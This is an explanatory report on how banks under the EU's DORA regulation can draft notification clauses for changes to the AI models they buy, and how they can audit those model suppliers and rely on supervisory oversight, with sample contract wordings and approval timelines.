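The bank can test a new model version before it reaches applicants only if the bank is told in advance. A change-notification clause requires the supplier to give notice of defined changes before they take effect. DORA requires several notice terms, but none mentions retraining, so the bank has to draft that part itself.

### What DORA requires in the contract

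Article 30(2) of DORA (EUR-Lex) lists the minimum terms for every ICT service contract. Four of them help with model changes:

- **Description of the service.** The contract must describe the service clearly and completely. If it promises "access to the provider's latest model", the supplier can swap models freely. If it gives a full dated version name, any other version is a different service.
- **Locations.** The supplier must give notice in advance if it plans to change the country or region where it provides the service or processes data.
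- **Service levels.** The contract must describe them, including updates and revisions.
- **Termination.** The contract must set out termination rights and minimum notice periods.

Article 30(1) also requires the full contract, including service levels, to be in one written document in a durable format. A notice period that appears only on the supplier's website fits badly with that rule, because the supplier can edit the page. The bank should copy the period into the contract.

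For critical or important functions, Article 30(3) of DORA also requires the contract to include "precise quantitative and qualitative performance targets" and a duty for the supplier to report certain developments. Under Article 28(7)(b), the bank must be able to terminate the contract if its monitoring finds circumstances that could alter the performance of the function, including material changes. DORA therefore sets out the bank's right to terminate after a harmful change more clearly than its right to be notified beforehand.

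### Does the reporting duty cover retraining?

Under Article 30(3)(b), the supplier must report "any development that might have a material impact" on its ability to provide the service effectively "in line with agreed service levels". A retrained model could start to return gross pay as net pay while the API stays available and responds on time.

On a narrow reading, the supplier has nothing to report. If the agreed service levels cover only availability and speed, the supplier still meets them. The word "ability" also suggests events such as a cyberattack or a financial collapse. Recital 72, which *Preamble 71 To 80, Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA)* reproduces, gives this view some support because it refers to developments that may impair firms' "ICT security".

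On a broad reading, a document reader that gets the figures wrong isn't providing its service effectively. Article 30(3)(a) calls for qualitative targets as well as quantitative ones, and the word "might" means the supplier must report a change before anyone knows its effect. The same recital says firms should remain "in full control of all developments" of the relevant kind. The termination right in Article 28(7)(b) would also be of little use if the bank never heard about the change.

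The narrow reading fits the text better when the service levels cover only availability, because the duty refers to those levels. The bank can therefore settle the question by choosing the right service levels. BaFin notes that agreements for AI systems typically cover latency and computing capacity, as well as performance, availability and security. A bank that copied this list without defining "performance" could leave out the accuracy of the answers.

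An accuracy target would solve the problem, but a provider may refuse one. OpenAI's standard services agreement of 1 May 2025, for example, doesn't guarantee accurate output and leaves the customer to evaluate its accuracy. The supplier may more readily accept a target of sending all of the bank's requests to the version the bank has approved, because it fully controls which version it uses. Switching to a retrained model would then breach the service level, so the supplier would have to report the planned switch on either reading.

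### A pattern in the subcontracting rules

The European Commission's regulation on subcontracting already contains a complete procedure for notice and objection. It works as follows:

1. The supplier tells the bank about a planned material change to its subcontracting early enough for the bank to assess the effect on its risks and on the supplier's ability to meet the contract.
2. The bank approves or objects within a "reasonable notice period" that the contract sets.
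3. The supplier goes ahead only if the bank has approved, or if the period has ended without an objection.
4. If the change exceeds the bank's risk tolerance, the bank must object before the period ends and ask for modifications.
5. The contract may give the bank a right to terminate if the supplier ignores the objection, goes ahead early without approval, or subcontracts something the contract doesn't allow.

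The regulation doesn't specify a number of days, and silence counts as consent. If notices go to the mailbox of a developer who has left, a bank could unknowingly lose its chance to object.

The procedure applies if the cloud platform replaces one model provider with another that counts as its subcontractor. It normally doesn't apply if the same provider retrains its model, because the companies involved stay the same. Retraining could affect payslips just as much, so it makes sense to copy the procedure into the clause on model changes.

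If a bank objects to a new release, it should stay on its current version while other customers move to the new one. A provider can't hold back a release from all its customers because one bank objects.

### What the large providers promise

Providers promise more about retiring a model than about changing one that stays in service. OpenAI and Anthropic publish their retirement periods online, and this section uses OpenAI's terms as of 18 November 2026 and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* as of 3 December 2026. Cloud platforms set their own dates. *OpenAI API Changes & Updates*, a third-party tracker, lists Microsoft's dates for OpenAI models. *OpenAI Service Terms*, on ConductAtlas, a site that archives companies' terms, quotes Amazon's cloud agreement for comparison.

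| Supplier | Before a model retires | Before other changes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models and 3 months for specialised variants; perhaps only 2 weeks for previews; less if safety or compliance requires it | Email if an update "materially reduces" functionality |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days for publicly released models | A list of withdrawn settings on the same web page, with no stated notice period |
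| Microsoft, for OpenAI models | Its own dates, such as 31 March 2026 for standard GPT-4o deployments | Automatic upgrades of those deployments from 9 March 2026 |
| Amazon | Its own dates for Claude models on Bedrock | Notice of "material changes" to a service |
| Google | Its own dates for the Claude models it manages | Depends on the customer's contract |

These are public terms, and a large customer may have negotiated better ones. Even the published minimums need checking against the notice vendors actually give. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027. That is three months' notice for what look like generally available models, and OpenAI doesn't explain the difference on the page. Anthropic gave 60 to 62 days' notice for each retirement it announced in 2026.

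Microsoft began automatic upgrades 22 days before GPT-4o's retirement, so a bank that planned around the retirement date could have been moved to a new model three weeks early. The notice period should therefore end on the first day the bank's model can change. Microsoft also listed 14 October 2026 as the retirement date for GPT-4.1, three months before OpenAI's own date for that model.

For other changes, OpenAI's agreement lets it update its services periodically. If an update materially reduces functionality, the customer has five business days from the notice to choose to terminate, and must then give 30 days' written notice. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* shows the five-day limit was still in the terms dated 1 January 2026. A bank could hardly test a new version in five business days, so it would have to decide whether to leave before it knew how well the version read payslips.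 OpenAI can change beta services without notice.

The notice period before a model is retired also depends on the contract staying in force. According to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Commercial Terms*, Anthropic may end its standard contract for convenience on 30 days' notice, half the notice it promises before retiring a model. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* let the company change or end its optional trusted-access programmes with "notice, if any". A bank should not build a loan tool on a model available only through such a programme.

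Financial-services addenda can improve on the standard terms. Microsoft's *Addendum DORA*, from December 2024, prevails over the company's general amendment for financial customers. It defines critical or important services as those the customer has configured to support critical or important functions, so the bank should get written confirmation that its model deployment qualifies. Microsoft's *DORA contract mapping* links the company's contracts to each requirement of DORA's Article 30 and of the subcontracting regulation. The mapping helps a bank check for missing terms, but DORA has no article on retraining, so a contract could meet every listed requirement without obliging the supplier to give notice of a new model.

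### Choosing the triggers

In the wordings below, the "Approved Version" is the exact release the bank has tested and approved. The "Supplier" is the company under contract with the bank, and may not be the Model Provider.

| Change | Strong wording | Fallback wording |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The Supplier shall give notice before it serves the Bank a model whose weights differ in any way from those of the Approved Version. | The Supplier shall not change the weights behind a pinned name, and shall give notice before it points an alias to a new version. |
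| New data categories | The notice shall name each category of training data that the Model Provider has added or removed since the Approved Version. | The notice shall state whether the Model Provider has revised its public training summary, and shall attach the new text. |
| Filters and system prompts | The Supplier shall give notice before it changes any filter or standing instruction that can block or alter the Bank's requests or answers. | The Supplier shall report such a change within two working days of making it. |
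| Precision and serving software | The Supplier shall give notice before it changes the numerical precision, software or type of processor that runs the Approved Version. | The Supplier shall give notice before it changes the precision, and shall give the Bank a dated log of the other changes. |
| Settings | The Supplier shall give notice before it changes a default or withdraws a setting that the Bank uses. | The Supplier shall list changed defaults and withdrawn settings in its release notes. |
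| Serving region | The Supplier shall process the Bank's requests only in Ireland, and shall give notice before it moves them to another country. | The Supplier may use the countries in the annex, and shall give notice before it adds one. |

Whether retraining triggers a notice depends on what the model's name refers to. Anthropic's older model names end in a date, but newer ones, such as claude-opus-5-5, don't. The contract should state that the name refers to one fixed set of weights.

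A supplier can cause problems for customers by withdrawing a setting, even when the new model is better. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the version of its API dated 21 October 2026. Under earlier API versions, its newer models reject any request that sets a non-default temperature. A bank that had lowered the temperature to get steadier answers would receive errors when it switched to one of these models.

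The bank has least reason to compromise on the serving region, because Article 30(2)(b) already requires advance notice of a change of location. The bank's fallback wording lets the supplier choose from more countries but still requires advance notice.

### The rest of the clause

| Part | Strong wording | Fallback wording |
|---|---|---|
| Materiality test | Every change on the list of triggers is material, whatever effect the Supplier expects. | A listed change is material if it could alter answers to requests like the samples in the annex. In case of doubt, the Supplier shall give notice. |
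| Notice period | The Supplier shall give notice at least 120 days before the Bank's service changes. | The Supplier shall give at least 90 days' notice, or the Model Provider's published period if that is longer. |
| Early access | The Supplier shall give the Bank access to the final new version on the day of the notice. | The Supplier shall give access within 10 days, and the notice period shall start when access does. |
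| Parallel running | The Supplier shall keep both versions available at the Bank's full volume until the notice period ends. | The Supplier shall do so for 14 consecutive days, which the Bank may choose. |
| Release notes | The notice shall state what changed and why, give the test results for reading documents, and list known faults. | The notice shall state what changed and which tasks the new version does worse. |
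| Emergency exception | The Supplier may skip advance notice only for a change that it needs to stop serious and immediate harm. It shall explain the change within 24 hours. | The Supplier shall explain the change within three working days, and may leave out details that would help an attacker. |
| Rollback | For 90 days after a change, the Supplier shall restore the previous version within 24 hours of the Bank's request. | The Supplier shall do so for 30 days, unless the previous version is unsafe to run. |
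| Objection | If the Bank objects within the notice period, the Supplier shall keep serving it the Approved Version for 12 months. | The Supplier shall do so for 90 days after the notice period. |
| Exit | If the new version fails the accuracy limits in the annex, the Bank may leave within 12 months and owes nothing for unused commitments. | The Bank may leave within 90 days and shall get back prepaid fees for unused service. |

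The clause needs one test for when the supplier must give notice and another for when the bank may leave. The supplier has to give notice before anyone has run the new version on the bank's payslips, so that duty must depend on something the supplier already knows, such as whether the weights have changed. The bank's right to leave can depend on results, and the bank could reuse the accuracy limits from its plan for adopting new versions.

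Early access matters as much as the length of the notice. If the supplier announces a version 90 days ahead but makes it available only in the last week, the bank has one week to test it.

The exit term should cover what the customer owes on leaving, because standard terms may penalise a customer that leaves. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, unpaid minimum commitments fall due immediately on termination, unless the customer terminates "for cause". A customer that left because of a harmful update could face a dispute over whether the update counted as cause.

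Damages are a poor substitute for rollback and exit. The same agreement generally limits each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months and excludes indirect losses, with exceptions such as gross negligence. If the bank paid €4,000 a month, it could usually recover no more than €48,000, which is less than a few bad loans could cost it.

### Why 60 days is too short

After a notice arrives, the bank works out which tools use the model and gets access to the new version. It tests that version, and a separate team validates the results. The bank then fixes any instructions that work less well than before. Next, it runs both versions in parallel on the same live documents but uses only the old version's answers. Finally, a committee decides whether to approve the switch.

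Anthropic announced on 23 November 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, exactly 60 days later. If the bank used that model directly from Anthropic and began work on the day of the notice, its calendar would look like this:

| Step | Days needed | Total so far | Finished on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake | 5 | 5 | 28 November |
| Testing | 15 | 20 | 13 December |
| Independent validation | 20 | 40 | 2 January |
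| Prompt repair | 10 | 50 | 12 January |
| Parallel running | 14 | 64 | 26 January |
| Committee approval | 10 | 74 | 5 February |

The bank needs 74 days, 14 more than it has. The old version becomes unavailable four days before parallel running ends, and before the committee has met. The bank then has no approved model for ten working days, from 22 January to 4 February. At 200 applications a day, staff would have to read 2,000 sets of documents by hand.

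The bank could save 10 days by overlapping steps, with the validators starting on day 10 while testing was still under way. It would save another six if the committee read its papers during parallel running and needed only four days afterwards. The total would then be 58 days, which leaves two days for anything that goes wrong in a period that includes Christmas. Skipping validation would save more time, but BaFin describes independent review, documented tests and a fallback procedure as typical parts of managing changes to AI systems.

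The bank can also start testing before the notice arrives. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic recommends as the replacement, was already on sale when the notice arrived. A bank that tests each likely successor when it comes out will often have done most of the work before it learns the old model's retirement date.

The 120 days in the strong wording allow for one failed attempt, because a second round of repair and testing would take another 25 days and bring the total to 99. The 90-day fallback leaves only 16 days after the first round, which is too short for a full second one.

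### The providers' case, and the customers' reply

Security is the best reason for limiting notice. If a provider has found a prompt that gets past its filters, announcing the fix months ahead would alert attackers to the weakness and leave it open until then. Customers can accept limited notice for urgent fixes, provided the provider tells them soon afterwards. But most retraining isn't urgent, and a provider that plans a release for months can tell its customers in advance.

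Providers also have trade secrets to protect. A detailed list of new training data could show competitors which datasets a provider has bought and what it is trying to improve. The bank doesn't need that detail if the provider tells it which tasks the model now does worse, and the bank can promise to keep that information confidential.

The cost of serving old versions is a stronger objection. Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new ones. *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, reproduces a 2026 email to customers in which the company gave reliability and simpler model selection as its reasons. If thousands of customers could each keep a favourite version indefinitely, the provider would have to run all of them, so the bank's right to object should have an end date, and the bank may have to pay for the extra time. OpenAI already offers some customers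 dedicated capacity for continued access after a shutdown, so an extension is at least technically possible.

The customers' case is weakest for serving software, which a provider may update too often for the bank to run a 74-day approval each time. A dated log is enough here because the bank can consult it if monitoring shows that the answers have changed.

Goodwin, which advises suppliers, recommends that they invoke DORA's principle of proportionality when financial customers cite regulation to justify contract demands. A bank that asks for 120 days' notice for both its loan tool and its email assistant invites that response. It should accept standard terms for the assistant and save its bargaining power for the loan tool. For the loan tool, it should insist on fixed weights, 90 days' notice starting when it gets access, and a usable exit, and be ready to give way on filters and the details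 of training data.

Banks may need to reopen contracts they revised recently. WatersTechnology's *Banks fret over vendor contracts as Dora deadline looms* (2024) describes a rush to renegotiate with thousands of technology vendors before DORA applied. A contract revised then could meet DORA's minimum terms without covering model versions.

### How notice clauses fail

If a contract doesn't define "material", the supplier decides which changes require notice. OpenAI's duty to notify depends on whether an update materially reduces functionality, and Amazon's on whether a change is material. If a new release starts to confuse gross and net pay, it still reads documents and returns three numbers, and it may be much better at programming, so the supplier could honestly conclude that functionality had improved. Listing the specific events that trigger notice avoids this argument.

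A notice posted only on a web page is easy to miss. Anthropic emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but tells those on cloud platforms to check the retirement dates instead of relying on an email. The bank in the loan example buys through a cloud platform, so it would have to keep checking the page or get its notices from the platform.

A vendor can also change the notice period it publishes on its website. The version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* page from about autumn 2024 promised at least six months' notice for most models and guaranteed that each model would be available until a stated date at least a year after launch. The company now promises 60 days' notice and calls its retirement dates "tentative". A customer whose contract included the old notice period would still be entitled to it.

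Even a notice that arrives may be unclear. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a customer who used a dated version of GPT-5 mini asked whether the undated name would disappear too. Their notice gave the shutdown date as 10 December 2026, but OpenAI's page lists both names under 11 December. Other thread titles on the forum that November mention an error in a retirement email and a shutdown missing from the page.

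The clause should require an email to a shared mailbox that lists every affected model name, the date and the time zone. As a backup, the bank can have its software check OpenAI's list of models each day, since the entries can include a shutdown date. This check would catch only retirements, so the bank still needs notice of other changes.

A cloud seller may promise more notice than the model provider gives it. If the seller offers 120 days but the provider gives only 60, the seller will break its promise unless it runs its own copy of the model and has the right to keep doing so. A seller can also offer less notice than the provider does. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* sets standard notice of only 14 days before a model leaves its platform, though the schedule may differ for models from providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

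Before signing, the bank should ask to see the notice term in the seller's contract with the model provider. It should also require the seller to pass on every notice within two working days. If the provider gives the seller only 60 days' notice and won't agree to more, the bank should plan for about 58 and have a tested alternative ready, because a longer notice period in its own contract with the seller won't keep the old model running.

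## Using audit rights, and what direct oversight adds

A notice clause works only if the supplier keeps to it. To check whether the cloud platform kept the approved version in service, the bank can use the audit rights that DORA requires in its contract. Few banks can send a team to inspect a large technology company every year, so banks also rely on certificates, joint audits and, for the biggest suppliers, the EU's inspectors.

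### The rights in Article 30(3)(e)

For services that support a critical or important function, Article 30(3)(e) of DORA, as published on EUR-Lex, gives the firm a right to monitor the supplier's performance continuously. The contract must include four terms:

- **Access, inspection and audit.** The bank, anyone it appoints and its supervisor have "unrestricted rights" to all three. They may copy relevant documents on site if these are critical to the supplier's operations. The supplier's other contracts and internal policies must not get in the way.
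- **Alternative assurance.** The parties may agree on another form of assurance if an audit would affect other customers' rights.
- **Cooperation.** The supplier must cooperate fully with on-site inspections and audits, including those by EU overseers.
- **Practical details.** The contract must include a duty to give details of the scope, procedure and frequency of audits.

These audit rights exist to monitor performance, so they clearly cover records of which model the platform served and who approved each change. They may not cover the training data, which the model provider may have collected before the bank became a customer. The bank has a stronger case for checking whether anyone trained a model on its applicants' documents, because its contract bans that.

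Article 30(3)(e) mentions only other customers' rights as a reason for alternative assurance. A server that reads the bank's payslips may also hold another lender's, so the platform could reasonably refuse to let an auditor browse its raw logs and instead run the auditor's search while the auditor watches. The article does not mention the supplier's own trade secrets, but a confidentiality agreement can protect those. In 2023 a firm asked whether the contract needs the term on alternatives even if the supplier already grants full access. The authorities rejected the question (EIOPA's *2751*), so including both the full-access term and the term on alternatives is safest.

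Under Article 28(6), the bank decides in advance how often to audit and which areas to cover, based on the risk. If the service is technically complex, the bank must also verify that the auditors have the right skills. An experienced data-centre auditor may never have examined how a company releases a model.

Some contracts limit customers to one audit a year. According to *Audit frequency limitations* (2025), an answer from ESMA, the EU's securities markets supervisor, the supplier may not impose such a limit. The bank may agree to one if the contract still allows an extra audit when the bank needs it, for example because it doubts that the supplier is performing properly. A sudden rise in misread payslips would be a good reason for an extra audit.

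### Relying on someone else's audit

Under Article 8 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024), firms should use these rights through their own audit or one by an appointed auditor and, "where appropriate", through pooled audits, certificates and audit reports that the supplier provides. A Commission explanation in a document from the Council of the European Union confirms that firms must use their own or an appointed auditor, while certificates and pooled audits are optional.

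The bank must not rely solely on certificates and supplied reports "over time". The regulation gives no number of years. A bank could probably use a report in the first year of a contract, but it should have a date for a proper audit in its plan. It may use certificates and supplied reports only if it meets eight conditions:

| Condition in Article 8(3) | What the bank should ask about the loan tool |
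|---|---|
| The bank is satisfied with the supplier's audit plan | Does the plan include the model service, or only storage and networks? |
| The scope covers the systems and key controls that the bank has identified | Does it cover the control that stops staff from replacing a pinned version? |
| The bank keeps assessing the content and checks that it is not obsolete | Does the report cover the months in which the bank used this release? |
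| Future reports will cover key systems and controls | Will next year's report still include the model service? |
| The bank is satisfied with the auditor's aptitude | Has the auditor examined an AI service before? |
| The audit follows recognised standards and tests whether key controls work | Did the auditor test real changes, or only read the policy? |
| The contract lets the bank request changes to the scope | Can the bank ask for filters and system prompts to be added? |
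| The contract lets the bank carry out its own and pooled audits | Does accepting the report leave that right intact? |

A bank that opened an account on standard online terms could easily fail the last two conditions, however good the report was.

In a pooled audit, several customers of a supplier share one audit. EIOPA's *DORA 252* deals with a supplier that is owned by the financial firms that use it and wanted a single auditor approved at its general meeting. EIOPA accepted pooled audits in principle. But each firm's board remains responsible for approving the auditor, scope, frequency and method, and each firm must keep the right to carry out its own audit.

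Banks can save a lot of work by pooling audits. If 30 banks each spend 40 auditor-days on the same platform, they use 1,200 days and the provider answers the same questions 30 times. A joint team could examine the platform more deeply in 200 auditor-days, or fewer than seven per bank. European banks and insurers have audited Microsoft, Google and Amazon this way through the Collaborative Cloud Audit Group, which Deutsche Börse started in 2017. The group shares its results with members, so outsiders can't judge how many faults it has found. A joint cloud audit helps with the loan tool only if the members include the model service in its scope.

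### What each method can show

| Method | Training data | Release control | Version integrity |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site audit | Whether the bank's documents went into training; other data only if the provider agrees | Who approved each change, for any dates the auditor picks | Whether the servers ran the approved weights |
| Pooled audit | The same, if the members ask | The same, though members must agree on priorities | Whether the control works in general, but perhaps not for this bank's service |
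| SOC 2 report | Normally nothing about content; perhaps a control that keeps customer data out of training | Good evidence if the auditor tested a sample of changes | Only if a control in the report ties a model name to fixed weights |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | That the company has a process for documenting its data | That it has a process for developing and releasing AI systems | Nothing about a particular version |
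| System card | Broad categories and perhaps a cut-off date | Which tests the provider chose to report before release | Nothing about what the servers ran afterwards |

A **SOC 2 report** is an accountant's report on a company's controls, based on criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months, so the bank needs a type 2 report to meet the condition on testing.

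The bank should read the report's scope before its conclusion. The report always covers security, but "processing integrity" (whether processing is complete and accurate) is optional. The report may also use the "carve-out" method, which leaves out the controls of the company's own suppliers. A clean report on the cloud platform could therefore exclude the model provider behind it.

Sampling also limits what an audit can find. Suppose the platform made 400 changes in a year and the auditor examined 25 at random. If one change had skipped approval, the auditor would have had about a 6% chance of seeing it. If ten had, the chance of seeing at least one would have been 48%. SOC 2 testing is better at showing that staff usually follow a procedure than at finding rare exceptions.

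**ISO/IEC 42001** is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An outside certifier checks that the company has policies, assesses risks and assigns responsibilities. Anthropic announced its certificate in January 2025. Such certificates normally last three years, with yearly checks. At the pace OpenAI set from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6, a provider would release between 11 and 39 models in that time. The certificate is useful when choosing a supplier, but it can't support the approval of a particular model version.

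A **system card** is the provider's own description of a model and its tests. It is often the most informative public document about a release, but it isn't an audit report. Under Article 6 of the delegated regulation, the bank may use it as "other relevant information" when assessing a supplier, preferably alongside independent evidence.

### An audit of the loan tool

**1. Setting the scope.** The bank asks whether all its requests went to the approved weights, who can change the filters and serving software, and whether anyone has trained on applicants' documents. It picks a period for the audit to cover, such as January to June. For building security, it can rely on the platform's SOC 2 report.

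The second step is to choose the method. The SOC 2 report covers approval of software changes but not which weights each model name refers to, so the bank appoints a specialist to check that. If the model provider runs the servers, the specialist needs access there too, using the rights that the subcontracting rules extend to subcontractors.

**3. Request the evidence.** The auditor asks for:

- the log of every model version deployed for the bank's service
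- a digital fingerprint of the weights on the day of approval and on later dates
- the approval records for changes to filters, system prompts and serving software
- the list of people and programs able to make those changes
- the bank's settings for data retention and training, with their history
- copies of the notices sent to the bank

The fingerprint, or cryptographic hash, is a short string that software computes from a file. If even one digit of the weights changes, the string will almost certainly change too. The platform can compute it in front of the auditor without handing over the weights, which are among the provider's most valuable secrets. The auditor must also check that the servers load the same file that was fingerprinted. A matching fingerprint does not show whether any filters have changed.

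Random dates are a poor choice if the bank already suspects a problem. Its own monitoring of the model's answers provides evidence outside the supplier's control, which the bank can use to choose the week the auditor examines first.

**4. Writing up the findings.** Suppose the fingerprints match on all 20 dates, but the platform changed a filter on 9 March without telling the bank. In the bank's records, the share of payslips returned without a figure rose from 1% to 3% that week. The auditor should report the missing notice as a breach and the filter as a possible cause of the rise, since the timing alone doesn't prove it.

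**5. Follow up.** Article 9 of the delegated regulation requires measures to correct shortcomings, a timeframe for those measures and monitoring of the result. The bank gives the platform 60 days to add filter changes to its notification process, then asks for the next three notices as proof. It also updates its risk assessment. If the likelihood of an unannounced change rises from 2 to 3, the risk score rises from 8 to 12, above the bank's limit. The bank can also replace the code for "no audit performed" in its DORA register with the date of the audit.

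If the platform refuses to fix the problem, the bank may be able to terminate the contract. Article 28(7) of DORA requires that contracts allow termination for significant breaches and for proven weaknesses in a supplier's ICT risk management.

### What happens in practice

Large cloud companies have had years to prepare for financial customers. A major cloud provider said at a March 2026 seminar, summarised in Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026), that it had undergone extensive audits before DORA and introduced DORA contract terms in 2024. Microsoft's contract mapping includes the audit terms.

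Specialist model developers have less of this history. OpenAI and Anthropic share security reports with customers through online portals, which helps with routine checks but doesn't give customers the right to inspect anything. A bank that buys from them directly will probably have to negotiate that right in an addendum. Published accounts of a bank auditing a developer's training or release process are hard to find, so it is unclear how much access a bank would get even with a signed addendum.

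Supervisors have published more about incidents than about audits. Firms reported 3,383 major ICT incidents in 2025, and nearly a third (roughly 1,100) began with a third party, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs 2025 report on major ICT-related incidents*. ESMA's *ESAs publish the first report on DORA major ICT-related incidents* notes that only 10% of the incidents were related to cybersecurity. An official at the Eurofi seminar said that 38% of major incidents reported by banks related to IT changes.

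These figures are a good reason to spend more of an audit on release control than on locks and passwords. They don't show how often AI models cause trouble, because they don't separate models from other software. They also leave out errors that nobody noticed, and the bank's 300 wrong affordability ratios might never have become a reported incident.

### The providers' objections

The cloud provider at the seminar wanted overseers to judge whether a service is resilient without prescribing specific measures. It also asked for proportionate treatment and for the rules to be interpreted the same way at EU and national level. Another industry speaker thought more standardisation would help suppliers. These requests are fair. If 500 banks each send a different questionnaire, the supplier has to spend much of its time answering them. A standard set of evidence on model changes would serve both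 sides better.

The word "unrestricted" has caused more trouble. In a question published by EIOPA, someone objected that unrestricted access seems to contradict strict national law on communication services. Model developers can also object on security grounds, because each outsider with access to the weights could leak them.

Under the supervisors' published answers, firms may choose a less intrusive method but may not give up their audit rights. This is a sensible compromise. Pooled audits reduce the burden, and alternative assurance protects other customers. Firms can check a fingerprint or watch a log search without a copy of the weights. The threat of a full audit also gives the supplier a reason to provide good evidence without one.

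### The EU's direct oversight

On 18 November 2025 the EU's three financial supervisory authorities published a list of the 19 critical ICT third-party providers (CTPPs) they oversee directly. The list includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators, telecoms companies and specialist financial technology firms, according to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*.

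ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the authorities selected the providers. They collected the registers that financial firms keep, assessed how critical each supplier was, and gave the likely candidates a chance to respond. Article 31 of DORA sets the criteria: the damage a large failure would do, the importance of the firms that depend on the supplier, their use of it for critical or important functions, and the difficulty of replacing it.

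Indirect use through subcontractors counts towards the third of these, so the bank adds to the evidence for designation when it lists the model provider at rank 2 in its register. Banks that list only the cloud platform make the sector's dependence on the model provider look smaller than it is.

Each CTPP has a lead overseer, which is the authority responsible for the firms with the largest share of assets among the supplier's customers. Its powers could be useful for AI models:

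| Power | Possible use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request information | Obtain release logs, incident reports and contracts with model providers | The supplier may decline a simple request, but not a formal decision |
| Investigate | Examine records and question staff about an unannounced change | The overseer needs the supplier's consent on premises outside the EU |
| Inspect | Enter offices and data centres, and seal records | Outside the EU, the supplier must consent and the local authority must not object |
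| Make recommendations | Ask for changes to updates, contract terms or subcontracting | The supplier may refuse if it explains why |

If a supplier withholds information or obstructs an inspection, the overseer can impose a daily penalty of up to 1% of average daily worldwide turnover for at most six months, so the maximum total is about 0.5% of annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €36.5 billion a year, that is up to €1 million a day, or about €182 million in total.

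A supplier faces no such penalty for rejecting a recommendation. It has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain its refusal, and the overseer can publish the supplier's name if the explanation is inadequate. National supervisors then tell the affected banks about the risks, and the banks must take them into account. As a last resort, a supervisor can order a bank to suspend the service or end the contract.

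The pressure on the supplier therefore comes largely through its customers. A bank could lose its model because the platform refused to change its release process, even if the loan tool worked well. Any recommendation about a supplier should go straight to the people responsible for the bank's exit plan.

A supplier's location may also weaken oversight. Clancy and Pielichata (2026), in *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list*, reported doubts about how much control EU regulators would have over US cloud providers. The same problem would arise with an American model developer that kept its training records in California. If the overseer can't inspect those records there, it must rely on the documents it has.

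### AI in the 2027 examinations

According to another Eurofi contribution from the same month as the seminar, oversight has been fully operational since January 2026 and subcontracting will be a focus. That could lead examiners to the model providers that supply the large cloud companies.

*Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026), the European Supervisory Authorities' joint statement of 31 July, reports that the overseers have questioned relevant critical third-party providers (CTPPs) about the most advanced AI models. The overseers have begun to add AI risks to their examination method and expect to cover the new threats in their 2027 examinations. The statement gives no findings about individual suppliers. Because the statement focuses on cyber risk, a cloud provider could do well in such an examination without anyone checking whether it changes models without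 notice.

Oversight may reach some model services before others. Google develops its own models and sells them through Google Cloud, which is on the list. A lead overseer's assessment focuses on services that support critical or important functions, so it could include a Google model used for lending. Specialist developers such as Anthropic and OpenAI are not on the list.

Officials at a Paris conference on 2 December 2026 indicated that specialist AI developers would probably meet the criteria in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, the authorities' joint oversight director, said that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the regime. Nobody announced a designation or a timetable.

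A developer can apply for designation under Article 31(11) rather than wait to be designated, and the authorities must decide within six months. A developer that applied on 1 February 2027 would have an answer by 1 August. If it was designated, oversight would start no more than a month after the authorities notified it. A developer based outside the EU would also need an EU subsidiary within 12 months of designation, or financial firms would have to stop using its services.

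Designation would give the overseer access that a mid-sized bank is unlikely to negotiate for itself. The bank would still have to do its own audits and tests. It might also learn little from an examination that finds no problems, since supervisors tell banks about the risks behind recommendations but don't certify that a model is safe to use.

### The UK's first designations

The UK named its first "critical third parties" in July 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *UK names Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Oracle 'critical'* that the designation took effect on 13 July and applies to Microsoft Ireland Operations, Google Cloud EMEA, Amazon Web Services EMEA and Oracle Corporation UK. The Treasury had found that more than 65% of UK organisations relied on the same four providers for their infrastructure.

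The British list is much shorter than the EU's and includes no specialist AI developer. It also covers only the systemic services that the four companies sell to the financial sector, so a UK bank that buys a model from one of them should ask whether the model service is included.

EU and UK regulators can help each other. Business Quarter reports that the EU authorities signed a cooperation agreement with the Bank of England, the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority in January 2026. Cloud platforms often run the same model service in both markets, so if one side's examiners found a fault in a platform's release process, it would probably matter to the other side's examiners too.

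### Outside audits of AI developers in the United States

Audits of the developers may begin sooner in the United States. Reuters reported on 3 December 2026 that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so some auditors may start work before they know the standards.

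Illinois has gone further and was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (those that build the most advanced models), the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote in July 2026. The audits start in 2028.

Such an auditor could see training records and release controls that a bank is unlikely to have access to. But the audits are meant to improve the safety of powerful AI, so a developer could pass one even if its newest model confused gross and net pay. The bank also has no say in the audit's scope and may not receive the full report.

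Under the EU's rules, the bank could use a published result as background when it assesses the developer. To rely on the report as audit evidence, the bank would have to meet the same eight conditions as for a SOC 2 report, including having the right to request changes to the scope. Neither a voluntary accord nor an Illinois law gives a European bank that right, so it would have to come from the contract.

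The audits would be more useful to banks if they tested whether a developer can change the weights behind a dated model name without leaving a record. This test matters for safety too, because an evaluation means little if the developer can later replace the tested model. A bank negotiating with a developer in early 2027, while the auditors are still planning their work, could ask for this test and a copy of the result.

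## Testing and approving a new model version

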